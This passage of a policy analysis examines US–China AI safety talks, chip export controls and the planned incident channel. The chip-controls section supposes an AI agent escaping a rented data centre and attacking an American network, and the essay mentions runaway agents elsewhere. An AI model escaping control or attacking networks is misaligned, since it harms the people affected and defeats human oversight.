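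China's foreign ministry has said much the same about the United States. On 28 September 2026, days after Xi and Trump agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue, Guo called talks with Washington an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone. In the same answer he asked for a central role for the UN, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In June a *People's Daily* article under the institutional pen name Zhong Sheng had also supported bilateral talks as a contribution to a global framework. These statements are good evidence that Beijing doesn't regard the UN as a reason to refuse bilateral talks, but weak evidence that it will accept obligations in them, because agreeing to talk commits it to little.

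Cai Cuihong demands that talks stay open to other countries. This could cause delay if those countries had to approve every step, but her other proposals suggest that she doesn't mean that. For example, China and the United States could start exchanging incident reports without anyone else's approval.

A Chinese diplomat could also argue that the United States, too, has chosen the forum that constrains it least, because it rejects global rules and prefers a private channel, where it faces one country instead of a majority.

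An appeal to the UN would be easiest to recognise as an excuse if it came in reply to a specific request. If American negotiators asked for a six-hour deadline for reporting runaway AI agents and the Chinese side answered that the UN should decide, that would look like evasion, because the two governments can set such a deadline themselves. If the Americans proposed worldwide testing standards, the same answer would be consistent with what China has said since 2023.

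## Whether chip controls must ease before safety talks can work

Chinese supporters of AI safety talks with the United States disagree about how to handle American chip controls. Some want Washington to ease the controls first, some want easing and safety talks to advance together, and others would keep discussing risk whatever happens to the controls.

### Three positions

Calls for the United States to ease chip controls before safety talks are usually made in general terms. After the Geneva talks of May 2024, unnamed Chinese experts said it was crucial for the United States to "abandon its constraints of technological protectionism", according to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). In November 2026, He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Chinese think tank, similarly told Global Times that Washington needed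 to take concrete steps to address the "negative factors" it had introduced, including a new chip rule. But he was discussing relations as a whole, and the experts of 2024 had also welcomed the Geneva meeting, so neither statement amounts to a refusal to talk.

Zhang Ao, Yu Yue and Li Ziyi, research assistants at a Fudan University centre on AI governance, come closest to the view that safety talks and the easing of chip controls should advance together. In the university's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), they call chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue. Chips make a convenient test because outsiders can count licences and deliveries but cannot measure concern about safety. The three expect phased technical consultations, not a single comprehensive relaxation of the controls.

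Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua would keep chip exports out of AI safety talks. He told AFP in May 2026 that leaving them to other meetings "may help create a better atmosphere", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. His colleague Xiao Qian argues that practical cooperation "should exist alongside competition". Liu Chong's shared definitions of dangerous autonomy and security incidents would suit a minimum framework that excludes chip exports, since the two governments could agree on them without changing any chip licences.

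Whether chip controls must ease first may depend on what the talks are for. Warnings about a runaway agent don't require China to give up any computing power, so they make sense under any controls. A joint slowdown is harder for China to accept while the United States restricts its access to chips, because the agreement would add to the slowdown the controls already cause.

### From the 2022 rules to overseas data centres

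The US Commerce Department issued the first of the current chip controls on 7 October 2022, to keep certain chips and supercomputer parts from helping China's military. A year later it extended the controls to less capable chips, more chipmaking equipment and more countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. China attended the talks in Geneva seven months after that extension.

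In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce the rule, but warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked breaking American law, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) explains. China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who helped implement this guidance might be liable under Chinese law, according to SHINE's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral bullying and protectionism'*.

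Washington has also relaxed some controls. In September 2025 it extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by them. In November, after trade negotiations with China, it suspended that change for a year (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). In January 2026 it allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip. Official AI talks were stalled both times, so neither concession can have resulted from them.

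Relief is also hard to define, and the H200 sales show how American and Chinese officials could disagree about whether the controls have eased. By May the Commerce Department had reportedly approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to Fudan University. The terms gave the US government a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which made Chinese officials worry about tampering and hidden access. The Fudan researchers write that China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" as a substitute for fair market access.

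Chinese companies that could not import the best chips could still rent them abroad. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion of the Diffusion Rule, the analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud services, and that much of the new data-centre capacity in Malaysia was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. The Commerce Department had earlier advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

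The department reversed this on 16 November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describe the main provisions:

- A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of combined computing power.
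- Data centres already providing that much have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence, which gives them until 17 February 2027.
- Advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also need a licence, with some exceptions.

Twelve million units of computing power equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is one per cent of the H200s that each approved Chinese company could buy in May. The rule took effect on 19 November, but the public can comment on it until 19 January.

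China's commerce ministry said on 17 November that the United States had "abused export controls" and departed from the two leaders' consensus, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted but also asked for consultation, and it did not threaten the AI dialogue. Two days later, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should coordinate on AI risks. Bessent said that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

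Chips and safety are harder to separate than Sun's suggestion implies, because the same officials handle both. The Commerce Department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, is also Washington's lead official on AI and discusses it with He Lifeng, China's chief trade negotiator.

The rule could also discourage the incident reports that dialogue supporters want. Suppose a Chinese company's AI agent escapes from a rented data centre in Malaysia and attacks an American network. American engineers would need to know which servers it is using, but the Commerce Department might learn from the answer that the data centre has been renting out computing power without a licence. The company would then have a reason to report late or leave out the location. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, believes an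 incident channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that whether it lasts depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Washington could promise not to use incident reports to enforce export controls. Every control would stay in place, but American officials would have to ignore some violations they learned about.

### Whether Beijing wants the talks for the chips

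Some Americans suspect that China wants safety talks in order to loosen the chip controls. Domino Theory reports that Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in the Biden administration, thinks China sees Washington's wish for talks as a chance to extract concessions. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire predicts that Beijing "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety" and recommends a narrow dialogue with "maximum pressure" on export controls.

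There is some evidence that chip controls must ease before safety talks can work. In Geneva, the Chinese delegation used a meeting about AI risk to object to American "restrictions and suppression". By July 2026, export controls and blacklists had replaced tariffs as the main grievance that Graylin and colleagues heard in Shanghai. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, Bloomberg's reporters suggested that giving Trump an unusually warm welcome in Shenzhen might be Xi's best way to stop the chip dispute from getting worse. They quote the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who said that divisions within the Trump administration gave Beijing a reason to preserve its relationship with the president.

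None of this is very strong evidence about the safety talks. A government that resented the controls would probably complain about them in Geneva whether or not it also feared AI accidents. Xi's hospitality was about the whole relationship, including trade and Taiwan, and Garcia Herrero was inferring Xi's motives as an outside observer.

China's willingness to keep talking is the first evidence against the suspicion. He Lifeng met Bessent in New York on 20 September 2026, less than two weeks after the American advisory on distillation, and the two sides agreed to more AI talks, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents and left chip controls out of it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Within a week, Trump and Xi agreed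 to set up an incident channel, although Trump said he would "rather not integrate" because America was leading, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

This record is strong evidence against the idea that China treats easing chip controls as a precondition for safety talks. It is weaker evidence against McGuire's view, because a government that hoped to trade cooperation on safety for chips would also keep talking after each new rule.

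A better argument against McGuire is that China has other ways to seek relief from the controls. If Beijing mainly wanted them lifted, it would do better to use rare earths as leverage, since American manufacturers need them immediately, and it did gain a concession through trade negotiations in 2025. It also showed little eagerness for the chips it could have had. Trump said China had chosen not to approve H200 purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips. McGuire could answer that Beijing was holding out for better chips on better terms. That is possible, since the H200 was not Nvidia's best chip.

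McGuire and those in China who demand relief first both assume that chip policy is the main influence on how seriously China talks about safety. They disagree only about whether pressure or relief would work. So far, talks have resumed after a partial easing in January 2026 and continued after a tightening in November, which is little evidence for either view.

Americans also disagree. Triolo argues that publicly treating Chinese progress as illicit makes technical dialogue harder. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations would consider loosening controls in return for a safety pact. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want to keep export controls out of the talks, much as Sun does.

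Mallaby's bargain would not necessarily mean China was acting in bad faith, since a country can want something in return for a promise and still keep it. The harder problem is that China could stop reporting incidents the year after a chip sale, and Washington could not take the chips back. Rented computing power is better suited to a bargain, because an American regulator could license it for six months and then refuse to renew the license. The November rule may therefore have given Washington something to offer in the phases that the Fudan researchers expect.

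### China's own export controls

In October 2026 China proposed controls on its own AI, which made it harder for China to complain about American controls. On 12 June the US Commerce Department had blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5, and by 7 July Chinese officials were already discussing export restrictions with their own AI companies, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026).

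The draft of 16 October is still a proposal, but a temporary duty to register exports of the listed technologies took effect the same day. Companies must register before they sell such technology abroad, license it to foreigners or come under foreign control. ChinaTalk traces the requirement on foreign control to Manus, a Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta. Chinese authorities later forced the two companies to reverse the deal.

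One of the draft's thresholds for licensing powerful models is 10²⁶ calculations in training, the figure the Biden administration used in 2023 and again in the Diffusion Rule. By 20 October no released Chinese model was thought to have reached it, and the largest had used about a fifth as much. The draft's threshold for model size matters more for now, because four Chinese models exceed it.

The commerce ministry says the draft is meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. Washington gives similar reasons for some of its own restrictions. Because China has made this argument itself, it can't easily object to the principle that a government may restrict AI exports for safety.

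China can still object to how the United States applies the principle. The November rule covers data centres in other countries and singles out customers from China and certain other states. For this reason, the foreign ministry called it "long-arm jurisdiction" in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. China's draft deals with technology leaving China and names no target country. It also lets foreigners keep using Chinese models through their makers' online services, whereas the American rule restricts remote use.

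This defence has weaknesses. According to etnet's *中國商務部：擬禁出口AI驅動惡意代碼生成與變異技術，確保AI處於人類控制之下* (2026), the commerce ministry promised easier exports for cooperation among members of WAICO. The United States has not joined, so the controls would not treat all countries alike. The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* argues that giving foreigners online access instead of a copy of the model keeps them dependent on a Chinese supplier. It also points out that the draft covers chip designs and software for combining different makers' chips, which carry no risk of misuse. Beijing, like Washington, appears to be protecting an advantage as well as preventing accidents.

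The draft could still make a bargain easier, because China now has restrictions of its own to relax. The two governments could also compare lists and agree on a few technologies that neither should export, such as tools for automated attacks on power stations.

### What would settle the matter

The clearest test will come when Washington next tightens the controls, or on 17 February 2027, when overseas data centres may have to cut off Chinese customers. If China suspended the AI channel but continued trade talks, it would be using safety as leverage over chips. If it suspended both, the decision would look more like a general protest. If it kept the channel open and reported a real incident through it, that cooperation would weaken the case for easing the controls first.

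China's terms in the talks would reveal more about whether McGuire's suspicion is right. If American negotiators proposed a deadline for incident reports, a Chinese demand to protect company secrets would be normal, but a demand for more Nvidia chips would suggest that China was treating cooperation on safety as something to trade.

Easing the controls would also test McGuire's explanation of why Chinese officials came to the talks. If Washington licensed the rental of more computing power and those officials then lost interest in incident reports, the explanation would have been correct.

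## What the official talks have shown, 2024 to 2026

Chris McGuire, the former Biden administration official, predicts that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. The official meetings since 2024 provide some evidence on whether he is right. The governments are known to have held only two working sessions on AI, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026. The other meetings were between the presidents, who also had trade, Taiwan and Iran to discuss.

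| Meeting | Led for China | Led for the United States | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | A Foreign Ministry department | National Security Council and State Department | No joint statement or project |
| Lima, November 2024 | Xi | Biden | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Xi | Trump | Agreement to start an AI dialogue |
| New York, September 2026 | Vice Premier He Lifeng | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | First AI session within the trade talks |
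| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | Xi | Trump | A regular dialogue and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Xi | Trump | No new written agreement known |

### Geneva and Lima

The two governments sent different kinds of officials to Geneva, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, with the science ministry, the state planning agency, the internet regulator and the industry ministry in supporting roles. The American side included senior officials working on AI safety and critical technologies. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as a way to steady relations, as climate talks had once been, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

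The two governments' readouts fit this interpretation. The American readout called the talks "candid and constructive" and described communication about AI risk as part of "responsibly managing competition". The Chinese readout called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive" and emphasised carrying out what Biden and Xi had agreed in San Francisco. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. China also wanted the United Nations to have the central role in AI governance, which the United States did not endorse.

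Biden-era officials complained that the Chinese delegates were mostly diplomats and generalists. The complaint is partly fair, since diplomats led the delegation. But it also included officials from the internet regulator and the industry ministry, which both regulate AI in China. The delegates may have been instructed to talk about chips, which would have made it hard for the Americans to tell whether they understood AI.

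Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed on the only specific limit on AI to come out of the official talks. The White House said both had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over decisions regarding the use of nuclear weapons". Geopolitechs calls this the first time the two countries' leaders had formally confirmed that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike by itself.

The agreement that Xi and Biden reached in Lima in November 2024 is evidence that Beijing will discuss more than its grievances. While American chip controls remained in force, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But he probably gave up little, because the agreement included no inspections or deadlines and neither president is likely to have wanted AI to make that decision.

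### The two-year gap

Both sides expressed interest in continuing in their readouts of the Geneva session. Two years passed before they agreed in Beijing to start a new dialogue, and another four months before officials held the next session.

Biden was still in office for the first eight months of the gap. His officials blame Chinese reluctance, and little in the record contradicts them. The next 16 months are harder to blame on Beijing. Many people expected Trump to restart the talks after he returned to office in January 2025, but his administration remained fairly lukewarm, Geopolitechs writes. American and Chinese negotiators concentrated on chips and computing power instead.

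### Beijing, May 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a government dialogue on AI. The Chinese government was the first to announce it formally, on 19 May, when Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two leaders had held constructive discussions and agreed to launch it. The White House had published a fact sheet on the summit two days earlier, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), but had not formally announced the dialogue.

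Trump told Fox News that guardrails were hard to agree on "when we are competing with each other", but also that "we want to have some guardrails". Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices.

The wider summit produced a similar mismatch. Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compares the two governments' readouts and finds that Washington emphasized deals while Beijing emphasized a doctrine. She calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". Both governments said they wanted "strategic stability" but meant different things by it.

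Beijing announced the dialogue first, which made backing out slightly more embarrassing. But the announcement also made Beijing look like the more responsible of the two powers, so it is only modest evidence that Beijing wanted the talks themselves.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

According to Asia Times (2026), Reuters reported on 21 July that the governments were planning an AI dialogue.

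Officials held a formal session two months later, during the eighth round of trade consultations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described it on 24 September as the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". The qualification matters because the first AI dialogue of any kind had been in Geneva. Xinhua's summary in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". This is close to the wording used after Geneva and equally uninformative.

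He Lifeng and Bessent chaired the session together, the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reports in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (roughly, "the China–US AI dialogue begins"). China had thus moved the subject from a Foreign Ministry department to a vice premier who runs its trade negotiations. According to the Arabic-language news site Arab48 (2026), Bessent said before the summit that the two sides had discussed a formal way to communicate about risks such as rogue AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state actors. American officials had complained that they could not get China to discuss such dangers in 2024.

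Xi then paid a state visit to Washington, and the two governments published separate accounts of the results. China's Foreign Ministry published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which The Korea Times quotes in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

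| Point | China's text | The White House's text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI |
| Next exchange | "in November 2026" | "by November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For AI incidents | For SI incidents |
| Choice of term | Not mentioned | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" |

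The two governments' passages on the dialogue are so alike that the negotiators probably worked from a common draft and each government inserted its own name for the technology. The White House fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), says the leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" for "the applicable emerging technologies". This claim is doubtful, because China's Foreign Ministry would probably have used the term if Xi had agreed to adopt it himself. He may only have accepted that the Americans would use it.

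Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not only systems far more capable than people. His explanation, CBS News reports, was that "artificial means it's fake, and it's not fake". This usage could affect decisions about whether to use the incident channel. If an AI agent built on an ordinary model shut down a pipeline, that would plainly be an AI incident, but a government that preferred to say nothing could argue that no superintelligence was involved. The easiest remedy would be a list of reportable events that didn't depend on the term "AI" or "superintelligence".

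No such list has been published. Arab48 points out that the White House document does not specify how the channel will work, which agencies will run it or what kinds of incident should trigger it. The Chinese text does not specify these either, but it includes a separate promise that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. The memorandum could also matter for AI if a malfunction involved weapons or military networks.

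Trump sounded less interested in safety measures than Xi did. Before the summit he wrote that superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that this was "China's position also". Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's statement at the White House that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI development under human control. After the summit Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that others wanted to stop its progress because it was ahead.

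Xi did not commit to anything, so his words are weak evidence that China would accept a limit. But it is hard to blame Beijing alone for the limited result, because the American president was publicly arguing against anything more ambitious.

### Shenzhen and the November session

On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. According to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (roughly, "when will the China–US AI dialogue first meet?"), on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, spokeswoman Mao Ning suggested asking the department in charge. The Foreign Ministry had led the Geneva delegation, but it was evidently no longer speaking for the talks.

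On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York that he expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should also "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reports that he did not say whether the incident channel was working.

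China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner and asked both sides to make cooperation the main theme. ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reports both speeches for Chinese readers. It puts "super intelligence" in quotation marks but uses "AI" when it refers to the risks in its own words.

Chinese statements that week supported the talks but complained about American policy. A Chinese-language *China Daily* editorial on 12 November said dialogue would help control risks, but accused Washington of contradicting itself by restricting technology exports at the same time. The next day Foreign Minister Wang Yi asked visiting Americans for more dialogue on AI and opposed treating too many subjects as security matters, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). China had made much the same complaint in Geneva, but the leaders still discussed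 AI a few days after Wang's remarks.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington's new chip rule. Trump's opening remarks were about Iran, trade and American farmers, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The two leaders also had to cover Taiwan, so they had little time to negotiate anything detailed about AI.

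The two sides described the AI discussion differently. Xinhua's account, relayed in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), includes Xi's general call for human control of AI but reports no agreement between the two leaders on military AI. Bessent told CNBC the next day that there was such an agreement. No known written statement from either government includes it.

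Bessent also described the understanding in two ways. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes. He also said that no "major military operation" should begin without a person. A single drone whose software chose a target and fired would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. Both versions are weaker than the Lima principle in one respect, because a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it.

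The leaders probably discussed the subject, since Bessent, the lead American official on relations with China, had just returned from the meeting. Xi's general remarks about human control could have sounded like agreement. But his negotiators could later deny that he had promised anything about weapons, and the Americans would have no text to show them.

Trump's own remarks add to the confusion. He said that both he and Xi wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But on the day of the meeting, Euronews ran the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The reports could both be accurate if Trump meant that each country should regulate its own companies, but this would leave little for a joint agreement to cover.

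Reports differed on the promised November session. The Korea Times took the White House's phrase "by November" to mean the Shenzhen meeting itself, but United Daily News reported that the two governments had confirmed a separate dialogue for 27 November and that their teams were settling the agenda and participants. Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) (roughly, "what China and the US should discuss next on AI"), an opinion article published after Shenzhen, also had a caption listing the next dialogue as due in November. Only the United Daily News report gave the exact date. It was unclear in early December whether the session had taken place, so New York remained the only confirmed working session since May.

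### Why Beijing agreed in 2026

At the 2024 talks in Geneva, the Americans raised China's own misuse of AI. In 2026 Bessent talked mostly about rogue agents and non-state attackers, which threaten both governments, so Chinese officials could discuss these dangers without first defending their own conduct.

Relations between the two countries had also changed. Trump and Xi had arranged to visit each other within a few months, and both needed results to announce. After the May summit, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute wrote in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* (2026) that China would have to make progress on the summit's promises before Xi's trip to Washington. An AI dialogue was an easy promise to keep. China listed it among the summit's results, between cooperation against drugs and the arrival of two giant pandas in Atlanta.

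This supports Geopolitechs' reading of Geneva, that Beijing seemed to value AI talks partly for their effect on relations with the United States. If so, the same motive could explain both Beijing's reluctance and its agreement, since it had less to gain from talks with a departing Biden administration than from talks with a president who wanted a trade deal.

Asia Times reports that some Chinese commentators said the Trump administration had asked for AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had just made with 28 other countries. Bessent, by contrast, had told CNBC in May that the Chinese were "substantially behind us", according to the transcript in Geopolitechs. People in both countries were therefore hearing that their own side had the stronger position, which may have made the talks easier to accept.

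Fear of an AI accident is the hardest influence to measure. Anthropic disclosed Mythos in April 2026, before the Beijing summit, so the disclosure could have affected the decision to start a dialogue. The attack on Hugging Face and Xi's public warning about loss of control both came in July, too late to explain what Beijing agreed to in May. But they may help explain why the September agreement included a channel for incidents, which the Chinese announcement in May had not mentioned.

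The renewed American interest and the exchange of visits fit the timing best. Chinese officials had probably become more worried as well, but it's impossible to tell from the public record of these meetings how much that mattered, because a government that only wanted a calmer relationship would also have signed the September text.

### Whether small channels are worth having

Negotiating in bad faith means making promises without intending to keep them, or keeping talks going for some other purpose. Beijing has made very few promises about AI that anyone outside China could check. For example, nobody abroad can confirm that a person controls every step towards a Chinese nuclear launch. The promises to hold a session in November and to open an incident channel are easier to check, but by early December the promise of a session was unresolved and the channel had no deadline.

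McGuire and other critics can still point out that China brought its chip complaints to Geneva, did not resume the sessions while Biden was in office, and agreed to resume them once a better relationship with Washington was on offer. It then handed AI to its chief trade negotiator. A government interested in AI safety for its own sake might have sent more specialists in 2024 and published some details of the channel in 2026.

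The weakness of this argument for Beijing's bad faith is that it applies to Washington too. The US government also lost interest for more than a year, put AI under an official who negotiates trade, and published no details. Trump said openly that he didn't want to share much.

The slow start of the incident channel proves little so far. The two governments chartered a Board of Trade in May 2026, and it first met, by video, on 13 November, according to The Straits Times. That took six months, even though both sides had detailed demands on trade and experienced staff. At the same pace, the AI channel would start work in about March 2027. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times after Shenzhen that working teams should now put the leaders' understandings into practice, which suggests that he also considered much of the work unfinished.

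Defenders of small channels can argue, without proving that Beijing is sincere, that the United States has given up almost nothing for these talks. Washington tightened its chip controls just before the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still went ahead with it and asked for more communication on AI. The September texts don't require either side to share models or technical secrets. The Americans risk losing some officials' time on a channel China never uses, but the benefit could be very large if China uses it even once during a real emergency.

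This is a good argument for a contact point and a regular meeting. It would not justify giving China something valuable in return for a promise that nobody can check, which is McGuire's main fear. It also assumes that American officials won't trust the channel too much. If they delayed defending a hospital network because they expected a call from Beijing, the channel could do harm even if the United States had conceded nothing to get it.

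The link to trade is a further weakness. He Lifeng and Bessent have the authority to get a quick answer from their governments, which the diplomats in Geneva probably lacked. But they also negotiate tariffs, and the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If the truce collapsed, they would have to exchange any warnings about a runaway AI agent while also running the trade war.

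## What limits Chinese participants

A Chinese delegate may refuse to discuss a dangerous model because they lack permission, because their ministry has no power over the company that built it, or because they are acting in bad faith, as McGuire expects. An American negotiator would find it hard to tell which. The evidence for limits on Chinese participants ranges from a published regulation to anonymous remarks to reporters.

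### Party lines

Chinese scholars may interpret the leadership's positions but seldom contradict them in public. They often attach their own policy to a phrase that Xi has adopted. In November, for example, He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization told Global Times that trade should advance alongside a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu Haixing, the head of the Party's International Department, repeated the phrase at a political dialogue with Americans in Beijing on 12 November, according to News' *China, US hold political dialogue as Xi set to host Trump* (2026).

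The proposals of Xiao Qian, Sun Chenghao, Cai Cuihong and Liu Chong differ in topics and methods, but none supports American chip controls or foreign inspections of Chinese laboratories. Fear of the censors might explain this, but so might ordinary national loyalty, since few American scholars want Chinese inspectors inside OpenAI either.

Scholars have some room to criticise. On 3 September Xiao faulted Beijing for having no clear public agenda for the talks, and Zeng Yi has argued for putting safety first in any attempt to build superintelligence. Both addressed English-language audiences, so these examples are weaker evidence of what a scholar can tell a Chinese audience.

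This is good evidence that scholars who publish stay close to the leadership's positions, but weak evidence of why they do, because it comes from what they wrote and not from any instruction about what to avoid.

### Permission to travel

The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. According to Timsina (2025), in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*, officials feared that travellers would reveal confidential information or that an executive might be detained as a bargaining chip. GZERO Media (2025) describes warnings from officials in technology hubs including Beijing and Shanghai, but no formal ban. Both articles rely on the Journal's report, which used anonymous sources, so they don't independently confirm it. The report is plausible,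 but nobody has published the advice itself.

Travel restrictions tightened in 2026. In May, Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to go abroad, where some had previously only had to report their plans. According to the story, carried by The Straits Times as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, the authorities choose people for their importance to the country as well as their seniority or employer. *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, in The Business Times, reported that by late September the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. Prominent university researchers have faced similar restrictions for years.

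Bloomberg's evidence is better than that for the 2025 advice, because its sources described a specific requirement and said officials had already notified several people. But the sources were again anonymous, the second report came from the same news organisation as the first, and the number of people affected is unknown.

The best-documented limit is a State Council regulation that took effect on 15 September 2026, published in Chinese and English in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). The commerce ministry and other departments may stop citizens from leaving China if those citizens have broken rules on export controls or technology trade in a way that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. The regulation sets no time limit for such a ban, whereas a ban for crimes committed abroad lasts between six months and three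 years. Officials must normally explain a ban in writing, but not if doing so could affect national security, so a researcher might first learn of one at the airport. Xinhua's English announcement, *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), mentions only that the regulation "refines restrictive measures".

The regulation allows officials to punish people who break rules. *841 号令深度解读* (roughly, "an in-depth reading of Decree 841"), written by Song and Guan (2026) for a Chinese law firm, explains that it does not make everyone ask permission before travelling. The approval system that Bloomberg describes, by contrast, also covers people who have broken no rules. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore considers the regulation broad and says outsiders will learn how China uses it only from actual cases, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel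 curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

None of these reports describes officials preventing an AI safety expert from meeting Americans. Organised meetings have continued. More than 30 Chinese and American participants met in Dubai in November 2025, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). In August 2026, Americans attended a Track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing that had AI on its agenda, as MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reports.

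The travel restrictions probably do most harm by keeping company engineers at home. A professor can discuss loss of control in general but is unlikely to know what DeepSeek's engineers saw in recent tests. In May, Xiao wrote that Track II meetings between experts had continued quietly. In September, she warned that Chinese and American researchers had fewer and fewer opportunities to engage directly, but did not say which government was more to blame. Both statements could be true if the established meetings continued while ordinary professional contact declined.

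### Secrecy and military AI

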